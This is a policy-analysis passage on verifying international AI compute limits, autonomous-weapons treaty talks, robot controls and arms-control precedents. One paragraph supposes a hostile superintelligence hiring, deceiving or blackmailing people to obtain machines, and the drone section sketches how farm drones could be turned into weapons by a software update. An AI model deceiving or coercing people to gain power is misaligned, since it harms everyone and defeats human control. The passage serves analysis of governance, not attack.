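Large computing sites can be detected partly by the electricity they need. An H100 chip uses up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can need about 7 megawatts, not including cooling. Satellites can also photograph the construction and sometimes detect the heat. These signs show that a building uses a lot of power, but not whether it is used for AI, since climate models and molecular simulations also run on large computers. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead inspectors to mistake other work for AI training.

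Satellites will not detect a site as small as sixteen H100s, which use about 11 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric ovens.

The best evidence of hidden sites of any size would probably come from people. Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence work first among methods for finding covert projects. He suggests copying an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors might be able to demand entry at short notice, a right that exists under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No state has used it, so there is no record of how well it works.

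The number of monitoring layers is a little misleading, because the methods may not fail independently at a hidden site. Six independent methods that each had an even chance of catching a violation would all miss it only one time in 64. But a hidden site has no taps or sensors, and security features inside the chips would help only if they could stop an undeclared chip from working. The remaining methods depend on people and are likely to fail together, because a project with a small, loyal staff is hard to discover through whistleblowers, interviews or spies.

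Detection can therefore fail even if everyone does their job well. An honest government may also have trouble proving that it has nothing to hide, especially if it keeps foreigners out of its military bases for ordinary reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence by first asking for an explanation, then conducting a focused investigation, and then perhaps temporarily shutting down the suspect machines.

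### How a threshold loses its force

So far the amount of computing that inspectors need to look for has stayed fixed, but algorithmic progress reduces it. Suppose that better methods divide the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor *a* each year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ ÷ *a*ᵗ after *t* years. It falls to 10²², the level below which the draft agreement requires no permission, when *a*ᵗ = 100. That happens after

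*t* = ln 100 ÷ ln *a* years.

The same progress affects the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored hardware. To give the same protection, the limit would have to shrink by a factor of *a* each year, reaching a single H100 after ln 16 ÷ ln *a* years.

| Yearly factor *a* | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 10²² | Years until 16 chips become 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
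| 16 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The factor of 3 is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues from historical trends, and MIRI used it in the draft agreement. Barnett, writing in August 2026, gives a range of 3 to 60 and cites work from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 60 comes from the more recent work. The 6 and the 16 are intermediate values that show how sensitive the result is to the rate. Nobody knows the yearly rate precisely, since the estimates differ by a factor of twenty. Across that range, though, the result changes only from about four years to about one, because it depends on the logarithm of the rate.

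A constant factor is also a simplification, because progress can come in jumps, as it did with the transformer. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important improvements have different effects in small and large training runs. If a method helps mainly at large scale, it won't make a run of 10²² FLOP as useful as the formula implies, and the threshold will last longer. The table is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

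The limit of 16 chips illustrates what is at stake. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

The cluster needs about 5 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 18 days to reach 10²². (The shorter times given earlier, two years and a week, assume a faster number format and higher utilisation.) Once progress had cut the compute needed for a given capability a hundredfold, it could train a model in about 18 days that matched one it needs 5 years to train today. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, that would happen before the most secure monitoring hardware was in wide use.

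Regulators could keep lowering both limits, but they would eventually be inspecting personal computers, which would endanger liberty. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable even if it is possible. The alternative is to slow the progress itself, which is why the draft agreement restricts research. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

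### Checking that nobody does the research

A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs because research needs so little equipment. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of those methods with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Eight is half the draft agreement's limit for an unmonitored cluster, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

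Other facts make monitoring easier. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need big computers to test them. Few people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Scher roughly estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands, and a government that recruited the best of them for a secret project might find it difficult to hide their absence.

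Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance. Eight are for covert projects, including sting operations and the whistleblower programmes and inspections already described. Twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves because their normal work is close to the banned kind. Auditors could work at these organisations permanently, as inspectors have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance and submit results before publication. Several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no banned work was taking place, which would be cheap but would do little to stop a competent cheat.

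Five more mechanisms cover how known chips are used. The last three are meant to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Scher accepts that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For instance, world leaders could declare publicly that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence even under orders, which might discourage people but would not show what they had done.

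He puts most hope in automated checks of declared organisations. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it contained a forbidden method, so no foreign inspector would need to see the rest. The system would have to be competent and resistant to manipulation, and inspectors would need to know that it had seen all the code. Inspectors could also examine the methods used in every large training run on monitored chips. A secret group might still invent something on a few computers, but it couldn't use the invention at a large monitored site without revealing itself. Inspecting training runs seems one of the more promising ideas in the catalogue because it doesn't require anyone to find the secret group first.

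A legal ban might slow the research more than inspections would. Scher guesses that if governments made the research illegal, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years in the table would become 42, and the 1.7 years would become about 17. But Scher calls his figure speculative, and it is doubtful that progress would slow in proportion to effort, because a small group of excellent researchers could account for much more than its share of the progress, particularly with state funding.

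All this assumes that people do the research, but AI companies are trying to automate it. If AI systems could do nearly all the work, a secret project would need computers but hardly any staff. Fewer people could blow the whistle, and inspectors would learn very little from counting the world's experts. Governments could monitor AI researchers more closely than human ones without violating anybody's rights, but only on computers they knew about.

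Scher remains uncertain whether countries could verify limits on research, and this uncertainty seems justified. A ban would probably stop open work by companies and universities and might greatly slow all other work, but nobody has shown that it would reveal a small, well-protected state project.

### Scattered training and finished models

Methods for training one model across many distant sites pose a further problem for rules that apply to large data centres. Until recently, the chips had to be close together because they needed very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips exchange results less often, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. GLM 5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, has more than 70 times as many, and it is unclear whether models trained across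 distant sites can keep up with the most advanced ones.

If training can be split among small clusters to avoid monitoring, regulators could monitor smaller clusters, limit the memory that unmonitored clusters may have, or ask intelligence agencies to look for cooperation between sites. The first two measures would affect many more innocent users. Ansari takes the strongest sceptical view from the researcher Mueller, who calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require total control of the world's computer networks. Mueller's view goes too far for current frontier training, which still depends on very large sites, but Ansari thinks it could become much more persuasive within a decade.

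Developers are also shifting some computing from training to use. A "reasoning" model can produce better answers if it runs for longer, so its abilities depend partly on how much computing power the user gives it. A threshold that counts only training FLOP omits this computing. If the longer runs need a large cluster, inspectors may already be monitoring the site. Small additional training runs are harder to monitor. Ansari cites an estimate that adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original training.

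Finished models are the most serious obstacle to monitoring. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models fill about one terabyte, so such a model fits on a cluster that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. The draft permits this on the judgment that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone released a model that was catastrophically dangerous, inspectors would have to control its use on small clusters everywhere, which Barnett thinks could be effectively impossible.

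Keeping a dangerous model's weights private would help, but it wouldn't restore the situation before the model was trained. Developers routinely make many copies of a model during training. They can delete every copy, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that none remain. Verification is therefore much more practical before anyone trains a dangerous model than afterwards. In the meantime, Barnett recommends inexpensive steps such as tracking chips, putting location checks in new ones and paying for research on monitoring. He considers a state's refusal to accept inspection reversible, but thinks algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

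## Can robots and autonomous weapons be controlled?

Customs officers can seize a robot at a border, and no copy survives when they destroy it, so robots seem easier to control than dangerous AI models. But robot parts are hard to restrict. The small attack drones that both sides fly in Ukraine often cost hundreds of dollars and use much the same motors, cameras and batteries as hobby aircraft. After an inspection, the owner can also install the software that makes a drone autonomous.

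### A drone before and after an update

Suppose a farming company owns 1,000 camera drones, each able to lift two kilograms. Like many consumer models, they can follow a vehicle at a distance of ten metres once the pilot taps it on the screen. To turn the drones into weapons, a programmer lets image-recognition software choose the vehicle instead of the pilot and cuts the following distance to zero. Somebody also has to attach an explosive, which is the only change visible from outside and can wait until the day of the attack.

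An inspector who visits before the update can count the drones, record their serial numbers, measure what they can carry and search for explosives. She can also compute a hash of the software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files. If it matches the hash of an approved version, the drones had approved software that day, but they could be running different software a week later. A 50-megabyte update takes 40 seconds over a 10-megabit-per-second link, so the company could update the whole fleet, one drone at a time, in about 11 hours.

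Manufacturers can build drones that reject any software without the company's digital signature, as many phones do. This would stop careless buyers and some criminals from installing other software, but an army could replace the drone's computer, and a government could order the manufacturer to sign whatever it wanted.

Limits on compute wouldn't help either. Suppose the recognition software needs 10¹⁰ operations to process one image, training takes three times as many, and the developer runs through 120,000 images 500 times. The total is

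3 × 10¹⁰ × 120,000 × 500 = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

which one H100 could do in a little over an hour. MIRI's draft agreement requires no permission below 10²² FLOP, more than 5,000 times as much.

After an attack, investigators may be able to identify the type of drone from fragments, and sometimes its maker. Even an intact memory chip may not show whether a person or the software chose the target, because the operator can set the same program to require human approval or not. The army that launched the drone may have a log of approvals but has little reason to share it.

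### How far autonomous weapons have spread

Nobody outside the armed forces can say with confidence how common autonomous weapons are. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that armies are adding autonomous functions to their weapons, but that public information doesn't always establish what part people played in a particular attack. For example, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that fighters in Libya had faced weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel didn't establish that any of these weapons had chosen a target by itself.

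Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) reports that drones in the Russian-Ukrainian war now have what soldiers call last-mile capability, in which AI takes over for the final approach. This lets a drone continue its attack even if an enemy jams the radio link. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by government experts, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Drones with last-mile capability are at the edge of this definition. If a soldier picks the tank and the drone only follows it, the soldier has selected the target, but a software update may be enough to let the drone make that selection itself.

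Armies also use AI to draw up lists of targets for other weapons to attack, as Israel has done in Gaza. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that the United States also used AI targeting in Iran and struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of that war. The average over 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which suggests that a rule requiring human approval would achieve little unless it also specified how much time and information the person must have. The rate doesn't prove that nobody checked the targets, since many officers could share the work and planners may have chosen some targets well in advance.

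Even campaigners, who have every reason to stress the spread of fully autonomous weapons, describe it as limited. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists as saying that drones that strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but that armies haven't deployed them widely. If so, governments could still write rules before the weapons become routine, though they probably don't have long to do it.

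### Thirteen years of talks

Governments have discussed such rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when the member states agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, which led to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Several delegations repeated this appeal in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

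The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. It last adopted a new protocol in 2003. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly used this rule to block negotiations.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and the result there has been lopsided every year. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes in the autumn, before the full Assembly.

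| Year | What the resolution sought | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164–5–8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | Informal talks in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the experts' text, with a view to negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Negotiations | 163 for, 5 against | Usually votes in December |

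The 2023 figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, the 2024 figures from the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, the 2025 figures from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Support stayed about level while the requests became firmer, which is an achievement for the campaign. But the resolutions are not binding, and which states oppose them matters more than how many do. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in the 2023 committee vote. In 2026 it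 voted against, with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It defines the weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires human judgement and control. To reach consensus, the chairman deleted one paragraph because some delegations thought the word "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. The transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) also records Armenia's regret that the draft didn't cover transfers of the weapons or their diversion to other users, a serious gap for anyone worried about proliferation. The report doesn't provide for the kind of inspections that supporters of an AI treaty have in mind, so an army could claim to comply without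 showing anyone its software.

The CCW's Review Conference, held about every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with this text. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. On 21 November, delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years, without deciding whether it would be binding. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", as the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

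So states will miss Guterres's deadline. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement". In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she points out that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. Russia can veto a protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026.

### Why some states object

At the September preparatory meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said the existing laws of war already covered autonomous weapons. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. India warned against stigmatising new technology or hindering legitimate research. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing law applied and suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their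 practice. In November it told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of such weapons that week, but it would not commit to a treaty.

These legal arguments have some merit. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whether a person or a machine carries them out. But accepting these arguments would leave each army to decide for itself how much human control is enough, and armies investing heavily in the technology have an obvious interest in requiring little.

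The opposition also extends beyond the five votes. Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, although France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though it depends on drones to defend itself.

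### Blinding lasers and landmines

The states that want a treaty have two main precedents. The first is a 1995 protocol in which the CCW's members agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used such lasers widely, and generals gave up little by accepting the ban because it still allowed range-finders and other military lasers. The United States, Russia and China all joined. The protocol has no inspectors, but it seems to have held.

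Anti-personnel landmines were already in the ground in dozens of countries when the CCW addressed them, and armies valued them. The convention restricted their use but did not ban them. Canada and other governments then worked outside the convention to write a complete ban, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Its roughly 160 member states have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack.

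Autonomous drones resemble mines more than blinding lasers, because armies already find them useful and expect to need more of them. They are also harder to check than either. A blinding laser is a distinct device and a buried mine stays in place, but a drone programmed to hunt people may look exactly like one programmed to hunt tanks. In Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026), the president of the ICRC cites the bans on mines and cluster munitions as evidence that states can restrict weapons. They can, but the record suggests that the states most likely to fight a major war don't join such bans, or leave them when they feel threatened.

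Supporters could still negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as was done for landmines. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Panama has suggested instead using Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. South Africa, South Korea and India warn that a separate process would divide the effort. A treaty without Russia or the United States would not provide worldwide control, because it would leave two of the largest users free. It would still be worth having, since it might discourage manufacturers and banks in the member states and make the weapons less respectable elsewhere.

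### What a ban is meant to do

Thierer argues that a ban on killer robots would do little to slow the AI arms race. The training calculation shows that his point about consumer hardware is sound for drones, though it fails for frontier models. Banning the weapons also wouldn't stop armies from using AI for intelligence, planning or cyberattacks.

Most supporters of a treaty aren't trying to stop the arms race, though. ICRC (2026) recommends forbidding autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects the user can't predict, and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A rule like this could succeed completely without slowing AI research, just as the laser protocol didn't slow research on lasers.

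A stronger objection is that autonomous weapons might spare lives. Russia told the preparatory meeting that such weapons could significantly reduce the harm in war. Machines don't panic, tire or take revenge, and an army that sends robots forward loses fewer soldiers. A drone that recognises a tank and ignores everything else could be safer for bystanders than an artillery shell. But a machine may fail to recognise that a soldier is surrendering, and a government that expects few casualties of its own may go to war more readily. Nobody has good public data on which effect is larger.

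The ICRC's proposal permits many of the uses for which the lifesaving argument is strongest, such as shooting down missiles or attacking armoured vehicles, so the main disagreement is over machines that select individual people as targets. Armies that want these machines should probably bear the burden of proof, since the machines' mistakes would kill civilians and outsiders would struggle to find out why.

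Such rules would be least effective against groups that ignore the law. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people, according to Anews. A treaty could require states to control exports and stockpiles, but it couldn't recall software or hobby parts already in circulation. Police would have to rely on measures they already use against home-made bombs, such as controls on explosives, and on jammers, nets and other defences.

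### Civilian and humanoid robots

Most robots have nothing to do with war. Factories use millions of mechanical arms, and several companies now make humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places built for people. Chinese makers include Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, and American makers include Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics. The Chinese company DJI has long dominated the market for small civilian drones.

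No part of this supply chain gives regulators a chokepoint like TSMC and ASML in AI chips. The nearest equivalent is the supply of powerful rare-earth magnets for compact motors, which comes mostly from China. When China restricted exports in April 2025, Elon Musk said the shortage had affected Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. But the same magnets go into cars, wind turbines and headphones, so a regulator couldn't ration them for robots without disrupting other industries. Designers can also use weaker magnets and accept a heavier motor. The precision gears in robot joints once came largely from a few Japanese companies, but Chinese competitors now make them too. Controls on either part would therefore need China's consent.

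Chip controls would work better on some robots than on others. A drone that recognises vehicles can use a cheap processor from an older factory. A humanoid that can do almost any household job may need a large general-purpose model, which its developer must train in a data centre that inspectors could monitor. Controls on frontier AI would therefore indirectly restrict the most versatile robots, but not simple, deadly ones.

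Existing international rules cover only parts of the field. The International Organization for Standardization publishes safety standards for industrial robots and for robots that assist people, but these are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 exporting countries, applies its strictest controls to drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, which excludes the farm drones in the example because they carry two kilograms.

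Car regulation offers the most useful model for controlling software updates. Under UN Regulation No. 156, manufacturers in participating countries must keep records of the software in their vehicles and check whether an update affects a feature that regulators have approved. A similar rule for civilian robots would be practical and would make accidents and hacking less likely. But the rule works because carmakers want permission to sell their cars, so it would not restrain an army, which can update its own drones without anyone's permission.

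### Which robotic risks could be existential

Drones could kill a great many people without threatening humanity's survival. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of the world's population, is about 1.2 billion people. If half of all attack drones each killed one person, an attacker would need around 2.5 billion drones to reach that threshold. At ten million a year, factories would take 250 years to build them. A swarm carrying a pathogen could do far more harm, but the pathogen would be the main danger, and its owner could release it without a drone. Industrial accidents, assassinations and lost jobs can be serious but fall far below the threshold.

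Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. An automated warning system that mistook an exercise for an attack could help start a nuclear war, especially if leaders had only minutes to overrule it. A government whose underwater drones could follow all of an enemy's missile submarines might also be tempted to strike first, a danger close to the "safe first strike" Bostrom described. It is uncertain whether even an all-out nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, but it is a more plausible route to one than any number of small drones.

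Robots could also make other existential dangers worse. A dictator with a reliable robot army would no longer need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. A hostile superintelligence could do without people more easily if robots already ran the power stations and chip factories. Limits on robots would be a weak defence against such a system, since it could hire, deceive or blackmail people until it had machines of its own. The limits would protect better against dictators, though dictators would be the least likely to accept them.

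A rule on nuclear command would need the agreement of only nine nuclear-armed states, which makes it a much smaller undertaking than controlling drones. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Their votes don't show that they want machines to launch missiles, because the resolution also looked forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and the American, British and French governments had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control. But such promises are even harder to check than promises about drones, because they concern software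 inside a state's most secret systems.

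## Would states agree, and would they comply?

A government may comply with a treaty that nobody can check if it would rather keep it than break it, and may violate one in front of inspectors if it expects to gain enough. So people who agree about what inspectors could find may still disagree about whether a treaty would hold, because they differ on how much a country would gain by building superintelligence while its rival held back.

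### Halting and racing

Suppose two states must each choose to halt frontier AI development or race. The table gives one state's payoff for each combination of choices. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| This state's choice | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Supporters of a halt and many of their critics could accept three of these payoffs. A shared halt is better than a shared race, and halting alone is worst, because the state loses its position and still has to live with whatever its rival builds. They disagree about the payoff from racing alone.

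Let *p* be the chance that the rival halts. Halting is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average. If racing alone pays 3, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Halting is better when

1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 1/2.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none runs off after a hare. Each state wants to halt if the other does, but they can still race because neither trusts the other. A state that thinks its rival has a 30 per cent chance of halting expects a payoff of 1.9 from halting and 2.3 from racing. If inspections raised that chance to 80 per cent, it would expect 3.4 from halting and 2.8 from racing. Good verification could therefore be enough to secure a deal.

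If racing alone has a payoff of 5, the expected payoff from racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival halts. This is one point more than the payoff from halting, whatever *p* is, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance does not help, since a state that is certain its rival will halt still does better by racing. Only a penalty changes the choice. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would cut its payoff to 3 and turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. If inspectors caught only half of all violators, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same effect.

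The simplest penalty is for the victim to start racing again. Suppose it discovers the cheating in time with probability *q*, and both states then get 2. The cheating state expects 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 5 − 3*q*. If *q* is above one third, this is less than the 4 it would get by complying. So inspectors would be useful in the dilemma too, as long as the victim could still catch up. If a head start of a few months were decisive, the threat to resume racing would not deter cheating.

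### Which game leaders think they are in

Whether racing alone pays 3 or 5 depends largely on whether the winner could control what it built. Suppose that sole possession of a controllable superintelligence is worth 6 to a state, that losing control of one is worth 0, and that the state's leaders put the chance of losing control at *r*. Racing alone is then worth 6(1 − *r*), which is 5 if *r* is one in six and 3 if *r* is one in two. The games meet at *r* = 1/3, where racing alone pays the same as a shared halt. (The danger also lowers the payoffs when the rival races, but it does so whether or not this state halts.)

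MIRI's researchers put *r* far above a third, so they expect governments to want a halt once those governments understand the danger. Someone who thinks a careful developer could align a superintelligence puts *r* well below a third. If this person also expects the winner to gain a lasting strategic advantage, they will think a treaty that relies on trust would encourage cheating.

If American leaders think *r* is low, Chinese leaders can't safely halt even if they think it is high, because they expect the Americans to race.

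Leaders may also believe that superintelligence is far off, or that AI will mostly make their country richer and stronger. They would then rather have both sides race than have both sides stop. Better verification would not help, because neither side would want the deal.

### Nuclear, biological and chemical precedents

The United States made the most ambitious offer of international control in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and had fewer than a dozen. Its delegate to the UN's atomic commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production and inspect the rest. No state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

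The Soviet Union instead wanted to ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones before controls began. In December the commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not proceed without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Stalin already had a crash programme and might have refused any offer, but the order of steps in the Baruch Plan gave him a good reason to refuse it. He would have admitted inspectors and stopped work while the Americans kept their bombs, which in the game means halting alone for an unknown number of years. The plans to pool the world's computing power resemble Baruch's authority and would probably run into the same quarrel over who gives up what first. The quarrel might be easier to settle for AI, because China is only months behind the United States and neither has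 a superintelligence to surrender, so the two could stop at the same time, which was no longer possible in 1946.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, was less ambitious. It let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspectors, and the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb during the 1970s. Nine countries have it now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

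The treaty deserves some of the credit for this fairly good result. But bombs were expensive, and several countries that could have built them, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection instead. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. An AI inspectorate might miss a hidden data centre in the same way.

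MIRI's draft agreement would be unequal in some of the same ways as the NPT, since the United States and China would run the regime and everyone else would follow its rules. Smaller countries might accept this in exchange for protection, as they did with nuclear weapons. However, an American security guarantee can replace a weapon more easily than it can replace a technology that a country also wants for its hospitals and factories.

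The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, when they seemed to add little to its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

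Soviet leaders could cheat on the ban on biological weapons with little fear of inspectors, and some of the programme's scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. This case is the most discouraging precedent for a ban on AI research, which also uses dual-use equipment in ordinary-looking buildings. It also counts against relying on whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, but about 15 years passed before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected and described it to the British. The precedent is less worrying for the largest training runs, because a data centre that uses as much power as a town is harder to disguise than a laboratory.

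The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declare their stocks and the relevant parts of their chemical industries to an organisation in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Some members cheated anyway. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017.

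Inspections and limits on chemical trade with non-members helped the Chemical Weapons Convention succeed, as did the major powers' view that chemical weapons were no longer much use against a well-equipped army. Private companies accepted inspections of their plants under rules that protect trade secrets, which is encouraging for AI. But the convention is poor evidence that a great power would give up something it considered decisive, as the failed Baruch Plan would have required.

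### Nuclear limits after New START

American and Soviet leaders later limited weapons that both considered decisive, though each side kept enough to destroy the other. The last treaty, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the treaty expired in February 2026, and no binding cap has replaced it. The two countries still apply a range of Cold War measures to prevent accidental war, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

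The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had about 12,240 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Russia had about 5,460, the United States 5,180 and China 600. The other six nuclear states had about 1,000 in total. China's total is rising. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) cites a Pentagon projection that it will reach 1,000 by the end of the decade.

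On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would agree to stop building weapons but would ask whether he would cut 2,000 of his own, so the argument is again about who goes first. Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may be a small sign of movement.

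The three leaders also repeated a sentence from 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the original declaration with helping to prepare for the arms treaties of 1987 and 1991. But the five recognised nuclear powers, including Russia, also endorsed the sentence in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so endorsing it is a poor predictor of what states will do.

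One proposed first step is a voluntary promise by the United States, Russia and China to stay below New START's limit of 700 missiles and bombers. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it loaded all its launchers. China might accept the limit because it would give up nothing. A cap on AI training set above what the participating countries planned to do might win agreement for the same reason, but it would also do little to restrain them.

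### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

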